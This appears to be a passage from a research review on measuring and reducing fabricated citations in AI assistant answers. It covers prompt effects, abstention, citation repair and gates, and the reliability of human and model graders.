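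Most of the numbers that the strict checker did not certify, 80 out of 126, were traceable. Some were in sentences with so many other numbers that the labels matched poorly, and others matched a wrong log entry better than the right one. The paper therefore advises sending uncertified numbers to a person for review instead of treating them as false. It also suggests using the checker and the language model together. Of the 129 numbers not used to tune any method, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

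### Asking the model for citations

A gate works on citations the model has already produced, but the prompt affects how many of them are false. Naboulsi tested this effect in a study with preregistered hypotheses and analyses. The study put 900 questions to 12 versions of open models, all without retrieval. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had obscure but real sources, and a third had no correct source. Each third was split equally among US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine.

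Three of the 12 were base models, which have only learned to continue text. The other nine had gone through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Every model answered every question under four conditions:

- the question alone
- a request for at least two academic citations
- an instruction to admit uncertainty instead of guessing at a source
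- a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, with no mention of sources

The last condition controls for answer length. Longer answers have more room for citations, so asking for sources might increase fabrication just by making answers longer. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation.

Among post-trained models, the request for citations raised the fabrication rate from 34.2% to 73.7%. The rate was 28.4 percentage points higher than with the request for length, so length does not explain the rise. The originally registered analysis, which accepted any citation confirmed by a database lookup, gave a difference of only 12.6 points. But 8 of the 20 such citations checked by hand were fabricated. Naboulsi then had a language model with web search recheck 6,852 of the database-confirmed citations, which raised the difference to 28.4 points.

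The rate for the three base models moved in the opposite direction, falling from 9.0% to 0.8%, mainly because they mostly stopped citing anything, which is not evidence of caution. When Naboulsi added three more models, the result for post-trained models hardly changed, but the new base model's rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

The rates by type of question, for all 12 models together, were:

| Sources for the question | Question alone | Citations requested | Uncertainty allowed | Length requested |
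|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| Obscure but real | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| None exists | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% | 68.1% |

The request for citations had its largest effect on questions with well-known sources, where the rate nearly tripled, probably because the prompt asked for at least two citations. A model that can produce only one good source may invent a second if it has no search tool.

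The citation counts support this explanation. The request did not make models more likely to cite something, since 66.6% of answers had a citation with it and 67.7% without it. But it raised the average number of citations per answer from 0.87 to 1.48. If each citation had been as likely to be invented as before, the share of citing answers with at least one invented citation would have risen from about 50% to roughly 69%, but it rose to about 78%. So most of the increase seems to come from the larger number of citations, and the rest from the extra citations being more likely to be invented.

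In one cell of the table, for questions with no correct source, the request for length produced more fabrication than the request for citations (68.08% versus 60.75%). Naboulsi notes that these are raw rates for all the models combined and draws no conclusion from the difference. Base models lower the rate for the citation request because they mostly stop citing when asked to cite. They probably don't explain the whole difference, because the study's fitted coefficients are slightly higher for the length request in post-trained models too. Models may also tend to name a nonexistent court case when asked to write three detailed paragraphs about it. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt won't produce false citations just because it doesn't mention sources.

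The study can't show why post-trained models respond this way. They may have learned that people reward answers with sources, or they may be following the instruction. Naboulsi showed that a careless reward could make the problem worse. A program that scored answers only by the surface features of their citations rated post-trained models above base models in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that share fell to about 52%, so the program was mostly rewarding quantity, as would a developer who used the citation rate alone as a target.

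The fabrication rates are uncertain, and less reliable than the differences between prompts. One person labelled all the citations used to check the grading, and about one in five of the citations that the grader marked as fabricated were real. The models were also fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and an assistant with a search tool might respond differently to the same request.

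### Letting the assistant decline

In the same study, telling models that they could admit uncertainty reduced the share of answers with an invented citation from about 34% to 11%, averaged over the three types of question. But the share with any citation also fell, from 67.7% to 31.9%. Among the answers that still cited something, about 35% contained an invention, compared with about 50% before. The models had become somewhat more selective, but most of the improvement came from citing less often.

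The share of answers that had citations and no detected invention also fell, from about 34% to 21%. Per 100 questions, the instruction prevented about 22 answers with an invented citation and lost about 13 with apparently sound ones. Fabrication fell most, by 41 percentage points, on questions with no correct source, although Naboulsi writes that the largest drop was for obscure sources. The study does not break down the sound citations by type of question, so it is unclear how many of the 13 lost answers concerned well-known works that the models could have cited correctly.

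DeepMind had demonstrated this trade-off much earlier with GopherCite, a question-answering model described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). They trained it to support each answer with a quotation from a page found through Google Search. The system could force the model to copy the quotation exactly. This prevents invented quotations with almost no loss of coverage, but it doesn't ensure that the quotation supports the answer.

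GopherCite produced several answers to each question. A second model, trained on human judgements to predict how good people would find an answer, scored them and chose the best. The system could then decline any share of questions the developer chose, starting with those whose best answer scored lowest. Human raters counted an answer as good if it was a plausible reply and its quotation was enough to verify it.

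| Questions | Good answers when attempting all | Good answers after declining about a third |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions from Google searches | 80% | 90% |
| Questions asking for an explanation | 67% | 80% |

These percentages don't count the answers GopherCite would have given to the questions it declined. If it declined exactly a third of 100 factual questions, it would give 60 good answers instead of 80, and about 7 poor ones instead of 20. It would avoid about 13 poor answers and lose 20 good ones. On 100 questions asking for an explanation, it would avoid about 20 poor answers and lose only 14 good ones. The percentage of good answers rises by a similar amount on both sets, but on the harder explanation questions, declining avoids more poor answers for each good one lost because more of the original answers were poor. The same base-rate effect occurs with a gate.

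The second model ranked the answers usefully, because declining a third of questions at random would have left the percentages unchanged. But it ranked them by how plausible and well supported they were. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Menick and colleagues found that a supported answer can still be false. Declining more questions does not solve this problem if the assistant is confident in a misleading page.

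The percentages of good answers also favour models that decline more often, such as the low-fabrication model that declined about half of its requests. Menick and colleagues avoided this by plotting answer quality against the share of questions attempted. Their plot lets developers compare two models at the same coverage and see how much answer quality improves as a model declines more questions.

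### Repairing a citation instead of removing it

The trade-off is less severe when an assistant can replace a bad citation. When the guard in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* flags a citation, it ranks the other passages the assistant retrieved by the words they share with the claim and proposes the best one. The guard makes the replacement only if the same program that flagged the original citation accepts the new passage. This check is necessary because a passage can share many words with a claim and still contradict it.

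*AtomCite* (2026) combines repair with removal for citations to pages of long documents. On a constructed test set where 34.3% of citations were correct, the system raised that share to between 87% and 90%, depending on the model it used, and kept about 92% of the correct claims. CiteFix, an earlier system, was good at finding the right page but could not remove claims with no support anywhere. RARR, also earlier, rarely acted on citations to the wrong page, and its edits damaged 6% of correct claims.

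Losing 8% of correct claims is a small loss when most citations are false. In *AtomCite*'s test set, it amounts to fewer than 3 correct citations lost for every 100 citations. In the thousand-claim example, where 90% of citations are correct, it would be about 7 for every 100.

Repair also fails fairly often. On naturally occurring errors, *AtomCite* found the right page in 51% to 59% of the cases that needed a new page. It searches only nearby pages, and in 69.3% of cases the right page was within two pages of the cited one. If the gate in the thousand-claim example catches 54 of the 60 misattributions and repairs half of them, the assistant delivers 675 correct citations instead of 648, and the citation rate rises from 65.6% to 68.3%. The larger loss, the 72 correct citations that the gate wrongly flagged, remains unless the system finds another good source for those claims too.

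A reviewer can recover wrongly suppressed citations by checking the flags. If someone checked all 144 flagged citations without error and restored the correct ones, the assistant would deliver 720 correct citations and 8 false ones, for a false attribution rate of 1.1% and a citation rate of 72.8%. Half of those checks would find nothing wrong. When only 2% of citations are false, the reviewer has to check about 93 and finds nothing wrong with 78 of them. Reviewers who are right to dismiss most flags may start to dismiss them too quickly, so review works best when false citations are common or flags are few.

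### Strict gates or coverage

A strict gate is most justified when a false citation does serious harm and nobody is likely to catch it. A lawyer who files a brief citing a nonexistent case can face sanctions, whereas one who has to look up a missing citation loses some time. A strict gate is also well justified for an automated system that acts on an answer before anyone reads it. In these uses, a false citation could easily do ten or more times as much harm as the loss of a correct one, which justifies removing many correct citations.

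Coverage matters more when the reader will open the sources anyway. A researcher who wants a reading list can discard an irrelevant paper in a minute but may never find an important one that the gate removed, so losing a correct citation may be the worse error. A strict gate also tends to remove correct citations to new or obscure work, which is often what a researcher needs an assistant to find. In Kim and colleagues' tests, some models flagged whatever they did not recognise, and databases are slow to add recent papers.

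Even within medicine, how strict a citation gate should be depends on the question. If the gate deletes the citation for a drug dose but leaves the dose, the reader has a number and no source to check it against. A strict gate protects this reader only if it also withholds the dose or clearly marks it as unsupported. But a doctor who asks for every reported side effect could be misled by a list that omits a rare one. The same assistant might reasonably use a strict threshold for the dose and a lenient one for the list.

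Strict gates may plausibly prevent harm beyond the answers they block, because users may lose trust in an assistant after a few bad citations. This effect would have to be measured, and users may also stop relying on an assistant that often declines to answer. Showing doubtful citations with a warning would reduce both problems somewhat, but only if readers pay attention to the warnings.

### Measurements that would decide between two settings

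A developer choosing between two gates should run both on the same citations and count how many correct and false ones each delivers, because false attribution rates alone can't settle the choice. If one gate delivers more correct citations and fewer false ones, it is better for any use. Otherwise, the developer can calculate how many extra correct citations the stricter gate loses for each extra false one it stops, and compare that with how many lost correct citations would be as bad as one delivered false citation.

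The citations should come from the product's ordinary use, so that the developer can estimate the base rate of false citations. But a natural sample contains few errors. If 2% of citations are false, 1,000 labelled citations include only about 20 false ones. If a gate caught 18 of them, its estimated catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. To estimate the catch rate more precisely, the developer also needs a larger collection of false citations that real assistants have produced.

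To measure the effect of abstention, a developer should have the system draft an answer to every question, including those it declines, and have graders assess the hidden drafts along with the delivered answers. The developer can then count how many good and bad answers the system withheld. To measure the effect of requesting citations in the prompt, the developer can ask the same questions with and without the request and count the correct and false citations per question. If the request adds five correct citations for each false one, it may be worth keeping for a reading list but not for a court filing.

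These counts can still mislead if fewer of an assistant's citations are checked. Kwon reports the share of flagged memories alongside the share that the gate could not check and the share of sources from which the system stored nothing, because a system could otherwise lower its flag rate by writing vaguely or rarely. An assistant's developer can likewise report the share of citations that could not be checked and the share of questions declined. If either share rises as the false attribution rate falls, some of the apparent improvement may come from checking fewer citations.

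## Whether the graders can be trusted

Counting correct and false citations requires a grader that can tell them apart. Evaluators mostly use four kinds of grader, and each tends to make a different mistake.

| Grader | What it does | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | Searches registers for the cited work | Flags real works that the registers lack or list differently |
| Entailment model | Tests whether the source's text implies the claim | Rejects sources that support only part of a sentence |
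| Language model | Compares the claim with the source under written instructions | Accepts sources that do not support the claim |
| Person | Reads the claim and the source | Overlooks details, or applies the scale differently from colleagues |

These errors can be large. In Naboulsi's study of citation prompts, automatic lookups matched human labels on only 46% of a checked sample. Because of the entailment error, ALCE's citation precision counts some useful citations as wrong.

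### People and GPT-4o at TREC

The largest comparison of human and model judgements of support comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams submit systems for a shared evaluation. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human judges on answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. For each sentence, the judges read the first cited passage and decided whether it gave full, partial or no support. They worked from scratch on 22 of the questions, but for the other 14 they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it.

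| | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from scratch (6,742 pairs) | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% |
| People, shown GPT-4o's label (4,165 pairs) | 43.5% | 25.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 49.1% | 31.9% | 19.0% |

When people worked from scratch, they gave the same label as GPT-4o on 56% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.33. Agreement rose to 72% when people saw the model's label. The increase doesn't show that GPT-4o graded those pairs better, because the label may have influenced their judgments and the questions were different.

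The disagreement matters most when an evaluator counts only "no support" as a false citation. The false attribution rate on the first set of pairs is then 34.7% according to people and 18.0% according to GPT-4o. If partial support also counts as false, the rates are much closer, at 59.2% and 53.9%.

GPT-4o tended to give higher support ratings than the human judges, but the humans were responsible for some of the mistakes. One sentence claimed that Taylor Swift had become "less naive and more discerning" in her romantic choices, and cited a passage in which a source calls her "way less naive". The human judge chose no support and GPT-4o chose partial support, which seems right. To investigate the disagreements, another human judge reassessed 537 pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27) than with the original judges (0.07). Both values are low, presumably because a sample of disputed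 pairs leaves out the easy ones. One extra judge can't establish the true error rate, but given this result, we shouldn't assume the first human label is correct.

The systems' ranking was more stable than their scores. Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two graders rank a list, was above 0.79, so if there were no ties, people and GPT-4o put at least 89% of pairs of systems in the same order. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026) gives a tau of 0.872 for an automatic judge of reports on news articles, but that judge checks whether the reports cover the expected points and does not grade citations.

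Thakur and colleagues conclude that language models can reliably replace human judges in deciding whether a source supports a claim. Their evidence is convincing when the task is to rank systems that differ clearly, but not when it is to estimate how many of a system's citations are false. It also doesn't extend to other kinds of judgement. When models judged whether passages were relevant to a question, the best agreed with people only 30% to 34% of the time, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026).

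### Graders that make the same mistakes

Evaluators can reduce errors by using several models and trusting them when they agree, but this works well only if the models make different mistakes. If three independent judges each missed 20% of false claims, all three would miss the same false claim only 0.8% of the time.

Zhou and Lin (2026) tested this in *JuryProbe* with three small models from different developers. They changed a number or a name in true claims based on Wikipedia, then asked the models, without showing them a source, whether the claims were true. For example, all three accepted that the baseball player Alex Rodriguez was suspended for 169 games, when the reference gives 211. The models unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims with altered numbers, about three times the 5.1% expected if their errors were independent. These figures exclude claims whose error GPT-4o could not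 detect, which makes it less likely that the models agreed only because the claims were too hard.

Larger models did not solve the problem. On 190 false scientific claims, the small models unanimously accepted 10 and a panel of larger ones accepted 21. The larger models also accepted more true claims, so part of the increase may reflect a greater tendency to accept claims in general.

Giving the judges a trusted reference eliminated unanimous errors on both the altered claims and the scientific ones. This is encouraging for citation grading, since a grader checking whether a source supports a claim always has the source. But the altered Wikipedia claims are easy cases because the reference directly contradicts them.

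Zhou and Lin's correction to their own results shows where this method fails. They built a control set by adding a contradiction, such as an impossible order of years, to each of 300 true claims. An earlier version of their analysis gave a false-accept rate of 0.000 for judges who always saw the reference, but that figure came from a simulation that used the correct labels in place of the judges' verdicts. When they ran the judges, the panel accepted 42 of the 300 claims, and the average false-accept rate over ten test splits was 0.138.

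The judges failed because their instructions were to check whether the claim was consistent with the reference. The reference contained nothing about the added contradictions, so it did not conflict with them. Without a reference, the same panel accepted only 1.3% of these false claims but also rejected about 45% of the true ones.

An assistant can add a detail from memory to an otherwise well-sourced sentence. A citation grader that checks only for contradictions will pass many such unsupported details, so the grader's instructions should require the source to support everything in the claim.

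### Unmatched references as false positives

A lookup that flags every reference it can't find will wrongly flag many real works. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Their first search by title failed to match 4.9% of references. Removing items that were not academic works, such as news articles, lowered this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again lowered it to 1.54%. These two steps removed more than two-thirds of the unmatched references before the researchers tried Google Scholar.

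The share of unmatched references had been fairly stable until late 2022, before language models were in wide use, so they treated that level as the ordinary error of their method and counted only the excess as invented. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, all preprint sites, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. From these trends, they estimated that the four collections would contain 146,932 invented references from 2025.

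Subtracting a baseline removes errors that stay constant, but it cannot identify which references are invented. It also assumes that ordinary mismatches would have stayed at their earlier level. If authors began to cite more works that the databases do not cover, the method would count the additional mismatches as invented references.

Other errors make the estimate too low. The method checks only titles, so it accepts a real title with made-up authors. It also accepts a work that has no record of its own if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it. The researchers found a growing number of references that exist only as citations in other papers, so an invented reference could pass the check once enough people have copied it.

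Many suspicious references turn out to be real when people check them by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined references in computing education papers published since 2021 and found 828 cases where the title matched a known paper but the authors seemed wrong. The most common cause, in 229 cases, was an error in the publisher's database, even though the printed paper had the right details. Another 188 were acceptable variants of real references. Only 225 had author errors serious enough to investigate as possible hallucinations.

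The researchers combined those 225 with 239 references whose titles they could not match. After repeated searches, they confirmed 30 of the 464 (6.5%) as hallucinated. They required clear evidence of false details before calling a reference hallucinated, so not all of the other 434 are correct. Seventeen of the 30 had a real title but false authors or other false details, so a title-only check would have accepted them.

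### What current tools miss

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five reference checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had problems, such as false titles, mismatched authors or wrong DOIs.

| Tool | Problems caught, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
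| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 49% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 52% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 61% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 25% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 72% |

Only about half of the flags from four of the tools were right, even though almost a third of the references had problems. HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than faulty ones. It is designed for papers in the format of one group of conferences, which may partly explain its result. The differences between tools are uncertain because the sample comes from only three documents. Still, all of them produce too many false positives to be used alone to decide that a reference is invented.

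Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors mainly to badly extracted references, incomplete records and limited database coverage. Better coverage would not fix a badly extracted reference, so developers need to test extraction separately.

### Counting unverifiable references

Some references can't be verified even after every search. The evaluator can count them as fabricated, count them as real, or treat them as missing and leave them out of the denominator. Suppose two assistants each give 200 references. For A, the evaluator finds 150, confirms that 20 are fabricated and cannot verify 30. For B, the evaluator finds 168, confirms that 26 are fabricated and cannot verify 6.

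| Treatment of unverifiable references | Fabrication rate, A | Fabrication rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as fabricated | 25.0% | 16.0% |
| Counted as real | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| Left out | 11.8% | 13.4% |

B is better if unverifiable references count as fabricated, and A is better if they count as real or are left out. Counting them as fabricated gives the highest possible fabrication rate and counting them as real gives the lowest, so an evaluator who reports both gives a range that contains the true rate. Leaving them out gives a single figure, but it assumes that fabrication is equally common among references the evaluator could and could not verify. This is unlikely, since an invented work is harder to verify than a real one.

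Checking a random sample of the unverifiable references by hand can narrow the range. If a person with access to more databases resolved all 30 of A's unverifiable references and found 12 fabricated, A's fabrication rate would be 32 of 200, or 16%.

### Correcting a rate for known errors

An evaluator who knows how often a grader errs can estimate the true rate without identifying which verdicts are wrong. Let t be the true share of false citations. The grader flags some false citations correctly and some correct citations by mistake, so:

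observed rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Collecting the terms in t gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × t + (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model graders, estimating their sensitivity and specificity from human labels.

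Suppose a grader flags 15% of citations as false, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.93, so it wrongly flags 7% of correct citations. After correction for the grader's errors, the estimated share of false citations is (0.15 − 0.07) ÷ (0.90 − 0.07), or about 9.6%. Of 1,000 citations, about 96 would be false, and the grader would flag about 87 of them. It would also flag about 63 of the 904 correct ones, so about 42% of its 150 flags would be wrong.

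The numerator is the observed rate minus the false-positive rate, and the denominator adjusts for false citations that the grader missed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues essentially did the subtraction in the numerator when they removed their baseline, the unmatched share up to late 2022.

### When the correction fails

The correction requires a grader that flags false citations more often than correct ones. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula divides by zero. When the sum is only slightly above 1, the formula magnifies small errors. At 1.1, for example, a one-point change in the observed rate moves the estimate by ten points. HalRef's sum is slightly below 1, so the correction could not be applied to its flags in that test.

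The corrected estimate also becomes negative if the observed rate is lower than the false-positive rate. With a specificity of 0.93, at least 7% of citations should be flagged, so an observed rate of 5% would give a negative estimate. This can happen by chance or because the specificity is wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. It based one estimate of specificity on only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates that used this estimate were below zero.

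When a grader flags nothing, no formula can recover the errors it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with customer-service-style transaction agents in which a language-model judge found no defects and people confirmed 23. Correcting the judge's count for that batch gives an estimate of zero at best.

A less obvious problem is that the grader's accuracy can differ between assistants. Suppose 10% of citations are false for both assistants C and D, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. Its specificity is 0.95 on C's citations but 0.90 on D's, perhaps because D writes longer sentences. The grader will flag 13.5% of C's citations and 18% of D's. An evaluator who corrects both figures with a shared specificity of 0.93 will estimate that 7.8% of C's citations and 13.3% of D's are false, even though the true rates are equal. *Bias and Uncertainty in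 LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates across models depends on the judge behaving the same way for each.

A judge can also estimate the overall rate well while making many individual errors. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out and changed the measured rate by only four percentage points. That judge would be more useful for estimating a rate than for accepting or rejecting individual answers, where all 24 errors would matter.

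### Adding sampling error

The corrected 9.6% is uncertain because the evaluator graded only a sample of citations and estimated the grader's accuracy from another sample. If the evaluator graded 1,000 independent citations and knew the grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 12%. If the evaluator instead estimated sensitivity and specificity from human labels on 100 false and 100 correct citations, the interval would widen to about 3.5% to 16%.

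Most of the extra uncertainty comes from specificity, because most citations are correct and a small change in the false-positive rate affects all of them. Labelling 1,000 correct citations instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 6% to 13%, while labelling 1,000 false ones instead would hardly narrow it.

These intervals assume that citations are independent, but errors often cluster in a few answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers at random 10,000 times. Each time, the method draws new values for sensitivity and specificity and applies the correction. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. An evaluator of citations could resample whole answers in the same way.

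### Automatic grading or human audit

Automatic grading can check far more citations than human grading. The TREC organisers could collect about 11,000 human judgements, which covered only the first source for each sentence, but a program could have graded every source. Automatic grading is also better suited to tracking changes over time, because a program can apply the same rule next year, whereas a new group of people may be stricter or more lenient.

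However, a repeatable grader can still be wrong. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) audited a program that graded answers to questions about financial documents and always gave the same answer the same score. It could mark "$8.4M" wrong because the expected answer was "$8.4 million". For one question, the expected answer included a detail the question had not asked for. Models from three companies sometimes volunteered that detail and got all 12 passing scores, while models from the other three got none. This fault created a difference between the companies, and rerunning the program would have reproduced it.

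Human audits can find such faults, but a small audit can miss many of them. Sánchez reviewed 25 answers that the program had passed and agreed with every pass, yet up to about 13% of the program's passes could be wrong. As a rough guide, finding no errors in n randomly chosen items is compatible with an error rate of up to 3 ÷ n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 items with no errors.

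People should also make their judgements before seeing the program's verdict. The TREC judges agreed with GPT-4o more often when they could see its verdict, and the labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* also showed the automatic judge's verdict. If the verdict influences people, the audit will overstate the program's accuracy.

For most evaluations, it is best to grade every citation automatically and have people check a random sample of both the flagged and the accepted ones. A full human audit is worthwhile when there are few citations or when a single error could do serious harm, as in a court filing. Even then, at least two people should label each citation independently, because the TREC results give little reason to rely on a single person's labels.

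### What a report should disclose

A reader needs at least the following information to judge a published rate of false citations:

- the rule for a false citation, including how the evaluator treated partial support
- the number of citations that the grader accepted, flagged and could not verify, and how the rate treats the unverifiable ones
- the grader's version, instructions and thresholds, with the databases it searched and the date
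- its sensitivity and specificity on citations from the assistants being tested, with the number of human labels behind each
- how many people labelled each citation, whether they saw the grader's verdict, and how often they agreed before discussion
- the observed rate and the corrected rate, with an interval that includes the grader's error
- any result that comes from a simulation or from assumed labels instead of the grader's actual verdicts
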